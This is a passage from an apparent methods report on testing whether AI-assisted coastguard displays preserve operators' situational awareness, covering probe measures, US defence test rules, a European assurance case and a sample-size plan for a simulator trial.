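- **with poor SA:** 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50%

In this invented example, good awareness cuts the failure rate from 50% to 26%, which would be a valuable improvement for a coastguard. Yet the correlation between awareness and interception is only 0.25, slightly lower than the average in the meta-analysis, because most of the variation in outcomes comes from decisions and luck.

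Errors of measurement weaken the correlation further:

measured r = true r × √(reliability of SA score × reliability of performance score)

If the two measures had reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as 0.26. Researchers have little evidence on the reliability of most SA measures, so nobody can say how large the correction should be. The correction also doesn't help an agency predict how an operator will perform, because the agency must rely on the imperfect score.

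Tests often restrict the range of awareness as well. Control-room operators have passed a course, so an experiment with them excludes people who can't read a chart. If the correlation across all potential operators were 0.50, but awareness varied only half as much among qualified operators, the correlation among them would fall to about 0.28. Testing novices and experts together creates the opposite problem. Experts tend to know more about the situation and also to be better at other parts of the job, so the correlation may be high even if awareness contributes little to performance.

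The link may also depend on how people do the task. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) compares people working with robots in a virtual building and in a real one. Their SAGAT scores were similar in both, but the scores predicted performance only in the virtual building. The researchers suggest a possible explanation. In the virtual building, more participants patrolled and had to work out where the next problem would arise. In the real building, they tended to watch from a central base, so success depended more on how quickly they could walk to each room. The lack of a significant correlation in the real building doesn't prove that there was none. Still, an agency can't assume that a link it has found in a simulator will hold in its control room.

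These explanations are all reasonable, but a defender of SA could use them to excuse any disappointing result. They become convincing only when researchers turn them into predictions. If unreliable scores are the cause, for example, studies with longer sets of probes should find higher correlations. If luck is the cause, SA should predict an operator's decision better than it predicts whether the smugglers got ashore.

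### Can a loss of awareness explain an accident?

Much of the reputation of situational awareness (SA) comes from accident investigations. *Situation Awareness and Team Performance* cites Hartel, Smith and Prince, who reviewed more than 200 aviation mishaps and found that a lack of SA was the leading causal factor. That finding is hard to interpret without knowing how investigators decided that SA was lacking.

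In 1995, John Flach warned that explaining failures by a loss of SA can be circular. Suppose the coastal operator lets the smugglers land. An investigator concludes from her failure to send the patrol boat that she had lost SA, then uses the loss of SA to explain why she didn't send it. Sidney Dekker has also criticised inquiries for using the phrase "loss of SA" to blame operators, when it mostly means that they didn't know something the investigator learned later.

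If a tester infers awareness from performance, as Bakdash and colleagues note that some researchers do, comparing the two is circular. Probes avoid this problem because the operator answers them before anyone knows the outcome. Staged events can introduce it. If the tester scores an operator as aware because she sent the patrol boat, and scores her performance by whether the boat went out, the two scores will correlate perfectly because they record the same action, so the correlation is not evidence that awareness predicts performance.

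Dekker and Erik Hollnagel objected more broadly in 2004 that the supposed link between SA and performance may be impossible to disprove. If an operator with good SA succeeds, the theory looks right. If she fails, its defenders can say that the link is only probabilistic, or that the tester asked about the wrong facts. Endsley and Sasangohar reply that Parasuraman, Wickens and Sheridan thoroughly refuted this critique in 2008. Dekker and Hollnagel have a point about a single operator on a single night, because no outcome could contradict the theory. Results from many operators can contradict it, but only if researchers say beforehand which probes should predict which actions and count the results that go against them. The "at least one" rule made it very unlikely that the theory would fail.

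Other critics doubt that SA is a single thing. Sarter and Woods described it as a label for a variety of mental processes. An operator may miss a boat because she was looking elsewhere, forgot it, or expected fishing boats at that hour, and "poor SA" covers all three. *Situation Awareness: Context Matters!* (2015), a commentary on Endsley's model, objects to treating the mind and the situation as separate systems, and contrasts this with a view of the mind as a means of adapting to what a situation demands.

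Testers can accept most of this and still use probes. "Physical fitness" is also a label for several things, and a doctor can measure lung capacity without defining fitness. But just as a doctor wouldn't prescribe a treatment for "low fitness", a tester shouldn't recommend that a display "improve SA". It is more useful to report that seven of 12 operators didn't know a radar station had failed. That finding is valid whether or not SA is a single ability, and the designers can use it to identify what to fix.

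### Awareness in the whole system

Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, who favour the theory of distributed SA, object to measuring awareness one person at a time. If awareness belongs to the whole system, adding up what each person knows makes little sense, because two operators may need quite different knowledge to do their jobs, and some of the system's information is in a database.

Researchers who take this approach often map awareness as a network. They go through recordings of what people said and did, pick out the pieces of information that came up, and draw lines between those that people or software used together. They can then mark who used each piece and when, and compare the network at different stages of the task. A simplified version for the invented control room might start from a list like this:

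| Information | Who or what has it | Who needs it | How it gets there |
|---|---|---|---|
| The northern radar station has failed | Status log | Operator | Status panel |
| The boat met a freighter | Track history | Operator, patrol crew | Alert, then radio |
| The patrol boat's engine is overheating | Patrol crew | Operator | Radio |
| The fishing fleet is staying in harbour tonight | Harbour master | Operator | No route |

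The last row is the most valuable. If the fleet is in harbour, a small boat at sea is much more suspicious, but nobody has arranged for the harbour master to tell the control room. SAGAT probes could show that no operator knew the fleet was in harbour, but not that the harbour master knew. The agency might therefore retrain its operators when it only needed to have the harbour master phone them.

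A network captures what people said more easily than what they understood but didn't say, so a quiet, well-informed operator may hardly appear in it. It also records which information people used, but not whether it was true. If everyone in the room wrongly believed that the northern radar was working, that belief would still be well connected. More connections aren't necessarily better, because a supervisor who receives every alert may miss the one that matters.

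A network also does not show that someone understood a message in time to act on it. Even if the status panel reports the radar failure, the tester still has to measure whether the operator would look at the panel.

The two approaches can be combined. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* reports a study that analysed information sharing among a military command staff as a social network. SAGAT questions also appeared on each person's screen twice a day during the training exercise. With both kinds of data, researchers can examine whether people who share more information also know more about the situation. A coastguard could use network analysis to see where information stops being passed on, and probe questions to check whether the last person to receive it has understood it.

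### Reading the two scores together

SA predicts performance only modestly, so a tester can't measure one in place of the other. If a new display raises the share of correct comprehension answers from 60% to 75%, the agency still doesn't know whether it will catch more smugglers. Bakdash and colleagues warn that improving SA may not meaningfully improve performance. Their correlations can't show whether it does, because they come from comparing people who know more with people who know less, not from an experiment that raises everyone's awareness. The tester has to compare the old and new displays directly and measure both awareness and performance.

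The two scores are most useful when they disagree:

| With the new display | Performance improves | Performance doesn't improve |
|---|---|---|
| **SA improves** | The display probably helps, though better awareness may not be the reason | Find out what stops operators acting on what they know, such as a lack of patrol boats |
| **SA doesn't improve** | Operators may simply be following the classifier, so test cases in which it is wrong | The test found no benefit |

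An operator who follows a good classifier without understanding the situation will usually perform well, so her performance score won't show the problem until the classifier makes a mistake. An SA score can show it earlier, which is a good reason to collect one even though SA scores predict average performance poorly.

Few agencies will be able to test enough operators to check the link between awareness and performance scores themselves. If the true correlation is 0.26, a test with 24 operators has about a one in three chance of finding it statistically significant, and raising that chance to 80% would take about 90 operators. A tester with a smaller group should choose a few pairs of measures to compare before the test, such as knowledge of the landing time and the decision to send the patrol boat, and publish every result with its margin of error. Other researchers can then combine these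 results with their own without guessing what the tester left out.

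## Which evaluation designs have been proposed?

After choosing its measures, an agency still has to decide what to compare the new system with, who will take part, and what result would count as a failure. Much of the published advice on these decisions comes from American military testing. Two maritime projects have also tested evaluation designs with human participants. One tested a border-surveillance system on the coasts of three European countries, and the other had students use a simulated chart showing many ships.

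### Writing awareness into the requirement

Testers judge a system against its requirements, so a vague requirement leads to a vague test. Military programmes often require a system to maintain or improve situational awareness (SA), but test teams have no standard way of measuring it. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* recommends fitting the requirement to the system's purpose. If a system might affect SA but isn't meant to improve it, the agency can require that SA doesn't get worse, and an established survey may be enough to check this. If the system is meant to improve SA, as most surveillance systems are, the requirement should state which of Endsley's levels will improve, and how. Testers should then measure SA objectively and compare operators using the new system with those using the old one.

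The classifier in the invented control room is meant to improve SA. A usable requirement for it might be: "Operators with the classifier will answer at least 10 percentage points more comprehension probes correctly than operators with the current radar display, because each alert shows where the vessel has been." In the earlier invented experiment, correct comprehension answers fell from 70% to 60% with the classifier, so it would fail this requirement. If the contract had required only "better situational awareness", the supplier could have cited the 20-point gain in perception as evidence of meeting it.

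The "because" clause helps designers decide what to change when a system fails. If operators never opened the vessel's track, the designers need to make it easier to find. If they opened it and still misunderstood the vessel, the track was probably the wrong thing to show them.

If the agency compares the new system with the old one, it doesn't have to guess what share of probes a competent operator should get right. But operators may have used the old display for ten years and the new one for a week, so the result reflects practice as well as the quality of the display. And if the old display was poor, a higher score on the new one is only weak evidence that the new one is good.

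A requirement to maintain SA is hard to test because a small test can easily miss a real loss. Suppose the share of comprehension probes that operators answer correctly is 3 percentage points lower with a new system, with a margin of error of 12 points. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the true change could be anywhere from a 15-point loss to a 9-point gain. The agency should decide beforehand how large a loss it would accept, and treat the requirement as met only if the test rules out a larger one.

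Green and colleagues also want testers to define SA the same way throughout a system's development. If engineers probe comprehension on an early version and the final testers ask only for self-ratings, nobody can tell whether later changes helped. The final operational test is usually the last chance to find a problem before the system is widely used, and tailored probes take a long time to prepare, so the agency has to plan for them early. All of this is advice from test specialists, who don't report having tried it.

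### Better than what?

*Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies report for the US Air Force, includes a measure of success that its committee calls fundamental. Under this measure, a person working with the AI should outperform a person alone, the AI alone, or an earlier version of the combined system.

The wording leaves open whether the system has to beat one of these or all three. Take the invented detection rates from the earlier comparison of operator and classifier, with one added for the previous version, all at the same rate of false alarms:

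| | Suspicious vessels detected |
|---|---|
| Operator alone | 70% |
| Classifier alone | 90% |
| Operator with the previous version | 75% |
| Operator with the new version | 80% |

The new version beats the operator alone and the previous version, but not the classifier alone. It passes if it has to beat only one of these baselines and fails if it has to beat all three. Requiring all three would reject many systems, since human-AI combinations do worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone. An agency may still have good reasons to keep a person in charge, such as a legal duty or the need to recognise new smuggling tactics. It should therefore publish all three comparisons and explain which one it based its decision on.

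The classifier-alone figure is easy to obtain, but developers have to run the classifier on the same scenarios that the operators see. If they used a score from last year's recordings, they would be comparing performance on different traffic. These comparisons measure performance, but to assess SA, a tester can compare operators who have the new system with operators who have the old one or none. The SA comparison cannot include the classifier alone because there is no operator to question.

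The committee acknowledges that early AI models often do worse than the system they are meant to replace. An early comparison could lead testers to reject a model that would have become useful, but a supplier could also use this argument to defend a model that will never be useful. Software that keeps learning while in use is even harder to evaluate, because the version operators receive may differ from the one testers approved months earlier.

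The committee also asks the Air Force to give human readiness the same weight as technology readiness. Technology readiness runs from level 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to level 9, where the system has worked successfully in real operations. Human readiness levels rate how ready a system is for people to use. According to the committee, people have made up for low human readiness in many fielded military systems by constantly intervening, much as the Army expected Patriot crews to do.

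In a report, the National Academies found that the Air Force had no "standard and repeatable process" for measuring how well people and systems work together. They recommended developing measures for this, including assessments of users' trust, and applying them from design until after the system enters service. The report's main weakness as an evaluation design is that it leaves the measures for others to develop and doesn't specify which facts an operator should know.

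### What the Pentagon's rules cover

American military test documents are either instructions and manuals, which set out what testers have to do, or guidebooks, which explain how to do it, according to slides from a webinar by CSIAC (2025), an information centre for the US defence community.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the rules for operational tests of AI-enabled systems. It took effect on 9 December 2024. A test strategy must include model metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall, and also a plan for evaluating how people and machines work together, so good model metrics alone don't satisfy it. Several of the things it tells testers to evaluate come close to awareness of the AI:

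| What testers evaluate | A matching question for the control room |
|---|---|
| How well the user can predict and interpret the system's actions, even outside its normal range | Does she know which tracks it is likely to miss in tonight's swell? |
| Whether the user can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour | Does she notice that it has stopped checking the north? |
| Whether the user can interpret its decisions and has confidence in it | Does she know why it marked the small boat? |
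| Whether the instructions and resources are good enough | Can she find out what to do when a radar feed fails? |

The list doesn't include SA, and like Article 14 of the European AI Act, it covers the operator's understanding of the system but not of the situation at sea. It includes workload, but defines it as the amount of work the system can handle, not the strain on the operator. However, the list supplements a more general test manual, which may require testers to measure SA or the operator's workload.

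The manual is much more exact about data. It separates the data developers use to train, tune and check a model from an independent set they never see. Agencies could usefully apply the same rule to tests of operators. If the developers of the coastal display knew that a probe would cover the northern radar station, they could print the station's status in large red letters and neglect the faults that no probe covered.

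Testers also have to describe how they will use simulation, including for rare and dangerous conditions. The manual favours mixing live equipment with simulators and computer-generated events. In the control room, an operator could watch real traffic on her usual screen while the tester added a simulated boat that met a simulated freighter. The tester would know what the simulated boat was really doing without hiring anyone to play a smuggler, but would not know what the real vessels around it were doing.

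These rules focus on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, as they did with the vessel classifier. The rules exclude generative AI until test procedures for it mature. The manual therefore doesn't cover an assistant that writes the night's summary, even though an operator who relies on the summary may get most of her understanding from it.

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation issued the manual. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut that would roughly halve that office's staff. Under the manual, the office approves exceptions for programmes on its oversight list, while other agencies plan and run the tests. The cut probably leaves fewer people to challenge a test plan that pays too little attention to the operator, though it doesn't itself change what testers have to evaluate.

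Other Pentagon documents offer more general support. In May 2024, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced four test frameworks, which cover models, human-systems integration, systems integration and operational testing. Human-systems integration means fitting a system to the people who use and maintain it. Separating these frameworks keeps a strong model score from replacing a test with users. CDAO (2024) describes the frameworks as "aimed at building trust" in AI-enabled systems. That aim is risky because a test should reduce operators' trust if the system deserves less of it. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for tests during development, instead refers to "calibrated trust" and says that testing both this and human-machine teaming is critical to avoiding costly rework.

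The most practical provision for measuring SA is in an older document, the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.89* (2020), which calls for real operators to work through whole scenarios in a controlled environment before operational testing. Testers can freeze the displays during these sessions and ask operators probe questions without making the later test less realistic, and they can still have a bad display changed.

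A test before deployment becomes less informative as the software and its surroundings change. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI*, argue that users need to take part throughout a system's life, and that traditional human-factors tests need adapting for AI that requires continued monitoring. The Pentagon manual requires programme managers to say in advance what would trigger another test after deployment. For the coastal classifier, the triggers might include a new radar or a change in smuggling routes.

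### An argument for the whole system

One experiment can't cover a system that combines dozens of functions, but an assurance case can organise the results of many tests into one overall argument. It consists of claims about the properties the system ought to have, evidence of what happened in tests, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports or contradicts each claim. Engineers in the chemical industry first used assurance cases to show that a plant was safe, and the method spread to railways, nuclear plants and medical devices.

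An invented example for the control room could be:

- **Claim:** the system helps operators decide in time whether to send the patrol boat.
- **Evidence:** 9 of 12 operators decided in time with the new display, compared with 6 of 12 with the old one.
- **Argument:** the new display shows when each boat could land, so operators no longer have to work it out.

A critic can object to this argument on the grounds that 12 operators are too few, or that an eye tracker showed most of them never looked at the landing time. The second objection would undermine the argument even if the improvement were real. An auditor using a checklist would only tick "landing time displayed".

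In *Building an Assurance Case for Assessing Novel Maritime Border Surveillance System*, Salmela, Keränen and colleagues (2025) describe applying this method to EURMARS, an EU-funded project that ran from October 2022 to September 2025. EURMARS combined coastal sensors, high-altitude sensors and satellites in one platform for border guards and coastguards. The platform was meant to support border surveillance at sea and on land, search and rescue, and monitoring of oil spills and structures at sea.

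The evaluators began with a goal structure. Its top-level goal was to show that the system had the capabilities and performance that border surveillance needs. Under this goal they set general requirements, which they divided into more than 140 specific ones, including nearly 40 for decision support. They then wrote acceptance criteria for judging whether the system met each requirement. Some criteria used objective measures of performance, such as time taken and number of errors, while others used subjective measures, including SA, mental workload and user experience.

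The project tried the system out at five events:

| Year | Event | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | First living lab (a trial with users in a realistic setting) | Bulgaria |
| 2024 | Second living lab | Bulgaria |
| 2024 | First demonstration | Cyprus |
| 2025 | Second demonstration | United Kingdom |
| 2025 | Final demonstration | A different coastal site in Bulgaria |

Each event lasted about a working week, including installing and dismantling the equipment. That makes about 25 days for more than 140 requirements, or over five a day. The evaluators could check whether the system had each required capability (verification), but they could find out whether the capability helped border guards (validation) in only some cases.

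The claim structure came after the tests and links the evidence to claims that mirror the requirements. The evidence consisted of developers' measurements of their own components' technical performance, survey answers from border authorities' staff and other end users, and the notes, screenshots and recordings that evaluators made while watching the trials. The method accepts both positive and negative findings, as well as findings that no existing criterion covered.

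The treatment of SA is the weak point. The survey can show that border guards felt better informed, but not that they were, and the observers couldn't see what a silent user had understood. If the organisers scripted a boat's movements, they could also have asked users where it was heading and scored the answers. An assurance case at least exposes this kind of gap, because a reader can trace the claim about awareness back to the survey. Outsiders can't do this for EURMARS because the requirements are confidential and the published diagram gives only numbers for the specific claims.

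Developers also kept changing the system, correcting problems between events and sometimes during them. This improved the platform but complicated the evaluation. If users in Cyprus overlooked a warning and the developers made it larger before the British trial, the Cyprus result would no longer describe the system that an agency would buy. Evaluators therefore need to record the system version for every piece of evidence and explain why any older result still applies.

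Salmela and colleagues conclude that the method was sufficient for assessing both the technology and its use. They didn't test this judgement by having another team evaluate the same system with a checklist. The assurance case was also incomplete when they submitted the paper. They hadn't finished analysing how well the system suited its users, and they published no SA scores.

They acknowledge that a thorough case takes a lot of time and expertise, which may be hard to justify where no regulator requires one. In a research project, technical data can keep arriving until the last month, leaving little time to analyse them. They suggest covering only some subsystems, or working in phases. A coastguard could follow this suggestion by building a case only for the claims that depend on an operator catching the classifier's mistakes.

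### Scoring people like a classifier

Accuracy, precision and recall can describe both people's decisions and a model's. In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026) calculated all three for people who sorted ships on a simulated chart. They also measured situational awareness and workload in the same sessions. They recruited 39 people at Université Laval in Quebec and analysed the results of 35, nearly nine in ten of whom were students.

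Each participant worked through a training scenario and then three test scenarios in varying order. In one test scenario, an attack had damaged some sensors; in another, hostile forces were planning a blockade; and in the third, hostile vessels were hiding among ships on a search and rescue operation. Every scenario lasted 12 minutes and contained 30 vessels. Participants had to check seven features of each vessel, such as whether its identification signal was on, and count how many were suspicious. A vessel with up to two suspicious features was classed as friendly, one with three or four as uncertain, and one with five or more as suspect.

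The features changed a third and two thirds of the way through, so participants had four minutes to check all 30 vessels, or eight seconds per vessel, before their information went out of date. They could look at the rules during training but had to remember them afterwards.

After each scenario, participants judged whether statements about it were true or false and rated their confidence in each answer. They also rated their workload and their confidence in their sorting.

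| | Training | Damaged sensors | Blockade | Search and rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vessels sorted correctly | 83% | 80% | 77% | 85% |
| Precision for suspect vessels | 90% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| Recall for suspect vessels | 73% | 71% | 60% | 75% |
| SA statements judged correctly | 57% | 61% | 67% | 59% |

When participants called a vessel suspect, they were nearly always right, but they missed between 25% and 40% of the suspect vessels, usually calling them uncertain and rarely friendly. A designer would need to know about this caution, which the overall accuracy of about 80% doesn't show. Software that finds more of the suspect vessels could help such people a great deal, even if it raised some false alarms, while software that makes the same cautious errors would add little.

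This could become a problem in the next phases of the research. Schulze and colleagues plan to add Cognitive Shadow, a program that learns how people make decisions and recommends decisions to them. They collected these results partly to train it. Developers usually train the program on experts' decisions. If it learns from the participants' answers instead of the correct ones, it may also learn to classify suspect vessels as uncertain, and its advice would confirm the participants' mistakes.

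The SA scores were low. Participants got 57% to 67% on true-or-false statements, where guessing would give about 50%. If they guessed whenever they didn't know, a score of 61% means they knew the answer to only about 22% of the statements. They saw the statements only after the scenario, so some may have forgotten things they knew during it. Participants were also overconfident, rating their confidence 8 to 14 percentage points above their scores.

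Participants had their highest average SA score in the blockade scenario, where they sorted vessels least accurately. They sorted most accurately in the search and rescue scenario, where their SA score was close to the lowest. There were only four scenarios, and the SA differences were small enough to be due to chance, so this doesn't mean that awareness made anyone worse at the task. The two scores may have measured unrelated things, since a person can count suspicious features without understanding the blockade. The published results don't show whether participants with better SA also sorted more accurately, which would be a more useful comparison.

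The researchers wanted scenarios that produced the same workload and SA, so that they could attribute later changes to the AI. They found no significant differences in either. The p-value reported for SA, 0.89, doesn't match its test statistic, which would give about 0.39, but neither value is significant. As with a requirement to maintain SA, the lack of significant differences doesn't establish that the scenarios are equal. The gap between 57% in training and 67% in the blockade could reflect a true difference from almost nothing to about 20 points. Sorting accuracy did differ significantly, with search and rescue easier than the other two test scenarios. The later phases will therefore need to use every scenario equally often with each kind of AI help.

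The researchers also excluded four low-scoring participants as outliers, so the averages describe people who coped reasonably well. Excluding outliers is common in laboratory research, but an agency would want to know why these participants did so badly, because an operator who performs like them could be working alone on a night shift.

In the second phase, participants will see the software's recommendation when they select a vessel. In the third, they will also see how confident the software is. Because every phase uses the same measures of performance, SA and workload, the researchers could learn whether the software improves participants' decisions but reduces their understanding. They will need to assign people to the phases at random, or differences between the groups could be mistaken for effects of the AI. The results will also provide little evidence about alerts that draw attention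 to a vessel, because participants have to select a vessel before they get advice about it.

### Realism, control and cost

The designs differ mostly in how closely they resemble real work and how much the tester can control.

| Design | Realism | Control | Cost | Objectivity of the SA measure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system against new (Green and colleagues) | High, except in sessions with freezes | Good where the tester knows ground truth | High, because probes need a task analysis | High with probes | Advice |
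| Person alone, AI alone and previous version (National Academies) | Depends on the setting | Good if all face the same scenarios | Higher with each added condition | No particular measure chosen | Advice |
| Pentagon manual | High in operational tests | Better when simulation fills the gaps | High | No particular SA measure in its list | Official rules |
| EURMARS assurance case | High | Low, because the system and conditions changed | Five events over about two years, plus analysis | Low for the survey | Trials held, no SA scores published |
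| Maritime threat assessment | Low | High | About 90 minutes per participant | Fairly high, but relies on memory | Results without AI |

Of the five, only the maritime study has published SA scores, and its participants had no AI. None of these designs has yet produced a comparison of what operators know with and without AI. Testers already have a method for this, since such comparisons exist for older kinds of automation, including the air traffic control study in which SA fell as automation increased.

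Realism and control conflict less in some tests than in others. Green and colleagues note that tests of surveillance sensors often already specify which targets will appear and when, so the tester knows the ground truth. In a free-running exercise between two forces, nobody can say in advance where everyone will be, so a tester may need a shorter, more tightly scripted session. A coastal control room is closer to the sensor test, because the tester can script one small boat and leave the rest of the night's traffic as it is.

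The design that needs the fewest resources is useful for finding problems that deserve a more extensive test. The 39 people recruited for the maritime study spent fewer than 60 hours on it in total, and the results showed that they were reluctant to label vessels as suspect, which overall accuracy would have hidden. A coastguard could check its own operators for the same reluctance by looking at recall for each class of vessel. It couldn't assume that its operators are equally reluctant, because the students in the study faced no consequences for missing a simulated smuggler or raising a false alarm.

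## How would a complete test be set up?

Suppose the invented coastguard must decide whether to replace its current radar display with the AI-assisted one. It wants to know whether operators catch more of the suspicious vessels with the classifier, and whether they still understand what is happening at sea. The test would take each operator two days in a simulator. Its figures are invented unless they come from a named source or a standard formula.

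### Every operator uses both displays

The tester could give the old display to one group and the new one to another. Detecting a medium-sized difference would then take 128 people, according to a statistics handout by Newsom (2026). If every operator uses both displays, about 34 are enough, because the tester compares each operator with herself and lasting differences in skill between operators cancel out.

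But an operator may do better on the second day through practice, and she can't work through the same scenarios twice. The tester therefore writes two sets of scenarios, A and B, and assigns operators at random to four equal groups:

| Group | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old display, set A | AI display, set B |
| 2 | Old display, set B | AI display, set A |
| 3 | AI display, set A | Old display, set B |
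| 4 | AI display, set B | Old display, set A |

In a counterbalanced test, each display comes first equally often and is used with each set equally often, so neither practice nor an easy set can favour one display.

Counterbalancing the order of the displays doesn't remove a carryover effect that occurs in only one order. An operator who relied on the classifier to search on Monday may scan the old display less carefully on Tuesday, but using the old display first does no such harm. The tester should leave a few days between sessions and compare the old display's scores between people who used it first and people who used it second. If the scores differ a lot, only the first session's results are safe to use, and the test loses most of its advantage of needing fewer operators.

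Operators have also used the old display for years, so before the test they need to practice on the new one until they meet the tester's standard.

### Why the tester has to stage the errors

Ten vessels of real interest pass in a normal week, and at a recall of 0.90 the classifier misses one of them on average. A week has 21 eight-hour shifts, so an operator would work 21 shifts on average before the classifier missed a vessel during her shift. Giving 36 operators one miss each would take about 750 shifts, and nobody would know when the misses had happened.

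Staging too many errors causes a different problem, because people may stop expecting the system to work and no longer use it as they usually would. To avoid this, Foyle and Hooey (2003), who worked on cockpit displays at a NASA research centre, suggest making 80–90% of trials normal. Their paper, *Improving Evaluation and System Design Through the Use of Off-Nominal Testing*, describes designers who planned too few or too many unusual events. One feared that such events would contaminate the data from normal running. Two others, who were testing alerting systems, put an alert in every trial or in about 90% of them.

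For the coastal operator, false alarms are part of normal running, since she gets about ten a shift. A miss is the rare event. Each day could therefore consist of ten 20-minute scenarios:

| Scenarios | At sea | AI display | Old display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A suspicious vessel | Correct alert | No alert |
| 4 | A harmless vessel that looks odd | False alarm | No alert |
| 2 | Routine traffic | No alert | No alert |
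| 1, always the last | A suspicious vessel | Missed, so no alert | No alert |

In this factorial design, every kind of event occurs with every display. The old display is most useful as a comparison when the classifier misses a vessel. If 30% of operators find the vessel with the AI display, the tester can't tell whether the rest missed it because the classifier didn't flag it or because it was hard to see. If 60% find the same vessel with the old display, the classifier's failure to flag it is the more likely explanation. The study of airport screeners lacked this comparison for packed bags.

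The missed vessels should come from recorded tracks that the classifier actually missed, because these may be hard for people too. In Bogani and colleagues' phishing study, the wrong advice likewise came from the model's own mistakes.

The test's four false alarms in 200 minutes are about the real rate, but its three correct alerts are far more than operators would normally get in that time. As a result, 43% of the alerts in the test are correct, compared with 4.3% at sea. Matching the 4.3% with three correct alerts would require 67 false alarms, or more than 50 hours of traffic per operator. Like the airport experiments, this test will probably overestimate how often operators act on correct alerts.

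### An operator can be surprised only once

An operator who has caught the classifier missing a vessel knows that it can happen and may search differently afterward. Newman and Foyle (2003), in *Test Scenarios for Rare Events*, conclude that most experiments on detecting failures yield only one valid data point per pilot. They cite a simulator study in which each pilot twice found another aircraft on the runway while landing, and reacted faster the second time.

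In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) measured how much an aid's earlier failure changes people's behaviour. They had 88 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen it fail (20%) followed that diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen one earlier failure (5%).

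These students received wrong advice, whereas the coastal operator gets no advice about the missed vessel. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, treat wrong and missing advice as separate errors and examine each at the first failure after a run of correct advice. The coastal operator has seen too many false alarms for another to surprise her, so only the missed vessel can be a first failure in this test.

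That is why the miss comes in the last scenario. Foyle and Hooey recommend rating each staged event by how much it would disturb the participant and later trials, and putting the most disruptive events last. In one of their simulations, the captain's display showed a wrong route that the first officer couldn't see, and one first officer sharply told the captain to communicate more. After that exchange, the crew would have been unlikely to behave normally in the next trial.

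To preserve the surprise, the tester keeps operators from knowing which scenario is the last, for example by announcing twelve and stopping after ten. Manzey and colleagues similarly told everyone to expect five half-hour blocks, although some sessions ended after one. The tester also gives no feedback until both days are over, so that an operator who overlooks the vessel on Monday isn't looking for another on Tuesday.

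Training can also make a failure less surprising. The results of Manzey and colleagues suggest that the coastguard would be wise to show new staff a missed vessel during their course. If it plans to do so, the operators in the test should see one beforehand too. The test would then measure how trained staff cope with a later failure, which is what the coastguard would need to know.

Testing each operator on one missed vessel gives only a rough estimate of how often operators find such vessels. If 11 of 36 operators find theirs, the true rate could be from about 18% to 47%. After both sessions, the tester can add a half-day with several more misses, but should report those results separately because the operators will by then be watching for misses.

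### How many operators?

The answer depends on the standardised difference, d. In a paired comparison, this is the average difference between the displays divided by the standard deviation of the operators' individual differences. Suppose operators answer 10 percentage points more comprehension probes correctly with the AI display on average, and their individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points. Then d is 0.5. The number of operators needed is roughly

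n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 7.84 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. An exact calculation adds two or three people, because the tester has to estimate the standard deviation from the same data.

| Standardised difference (d) | Formula | Operators needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31 | 34 |
| 0.4 | 49 | 52 |
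| 0.3 | 87 | 90 |

Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, gives the same 52 participants for a d of 0.4, which he considers a good first estimate of the smallest effect worth studying in psychology. He notes that this is more than researchers usually test.

Brysbaert warns against estimating d by first trying the displays on a few operators. Studies with about 20 people that compared the vocabularies of old and young adults produced values of d from −1.5 to 2.5, although the larger studies show that older adults know more words. A small trial is still a good way to find out whether the simulator works. Lakens, in *Sample Size Justification*, recommends choosing d by considering the smallest effect that would matter in practice. The coastguard decides that a gain of less than 10 points in comprehension wouldn't justify the cost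 of the new display. It plans for a d of 0.5 and recruits 36 operators, so that the four groups are equal.

Asking each operator more probes can reduce the number of operators needed, because each score then depends less on chance. Suppose the displays' real effect varies between operators with a standard deviation of 10 points, and operators get about 70% of probes right. If all answers were independent, the coastguard would need about 43 operators with 10 comprehension probes per display, 27 with 20 probes, and 19 with 40. But an operator who misreads a scenario will get several probes wrong for the same reason, so 40 probes over ten scenarios may provide little more information than ten probes.

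The scenarios are a sample of the nights an operator might face. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, point out that most power formulas don't cover designs in which a sample of people responds to a sample of materials. Adding operators can't make up for too few kinds of night. The analysis should allow for differences between scenarios as well as between people, as Bogani and colleagues did for e-mails and participants.

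### If there are only 12 operators

Many control rooms don't have 36 trained operators. With 12, the test has about a 35% chance of detecting a d of 0.5 and about a 16% chance of detecting a d of 0.3. The chance reaches 80% only at a d of about 0.9, which here is an 18-point change in comprehension.

If these 12 people are the only ones who will ever use the display, the coastguard has tested everyone, which Lakens accepts as a complete justification for the sample size. There is then no uncertainty about other operators, but the results could still differ on other nights. The coastguard can reduce this uncertainty by giving the same 12 people more scenarios over more days, though each person can experience a first failure only once.

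The test should also report a range, not just a verdict. With 12 operators and a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, so a measured gain of 10 points would be compatible with anything from a 3-point loss to a 23-point gain. Such an imprecise result may still be useful. Lakens notes that when somebody has to decide anyway, even a little data makes a mistake less likely. Neighbouring coastguards could run the same scenarios and pool their results.

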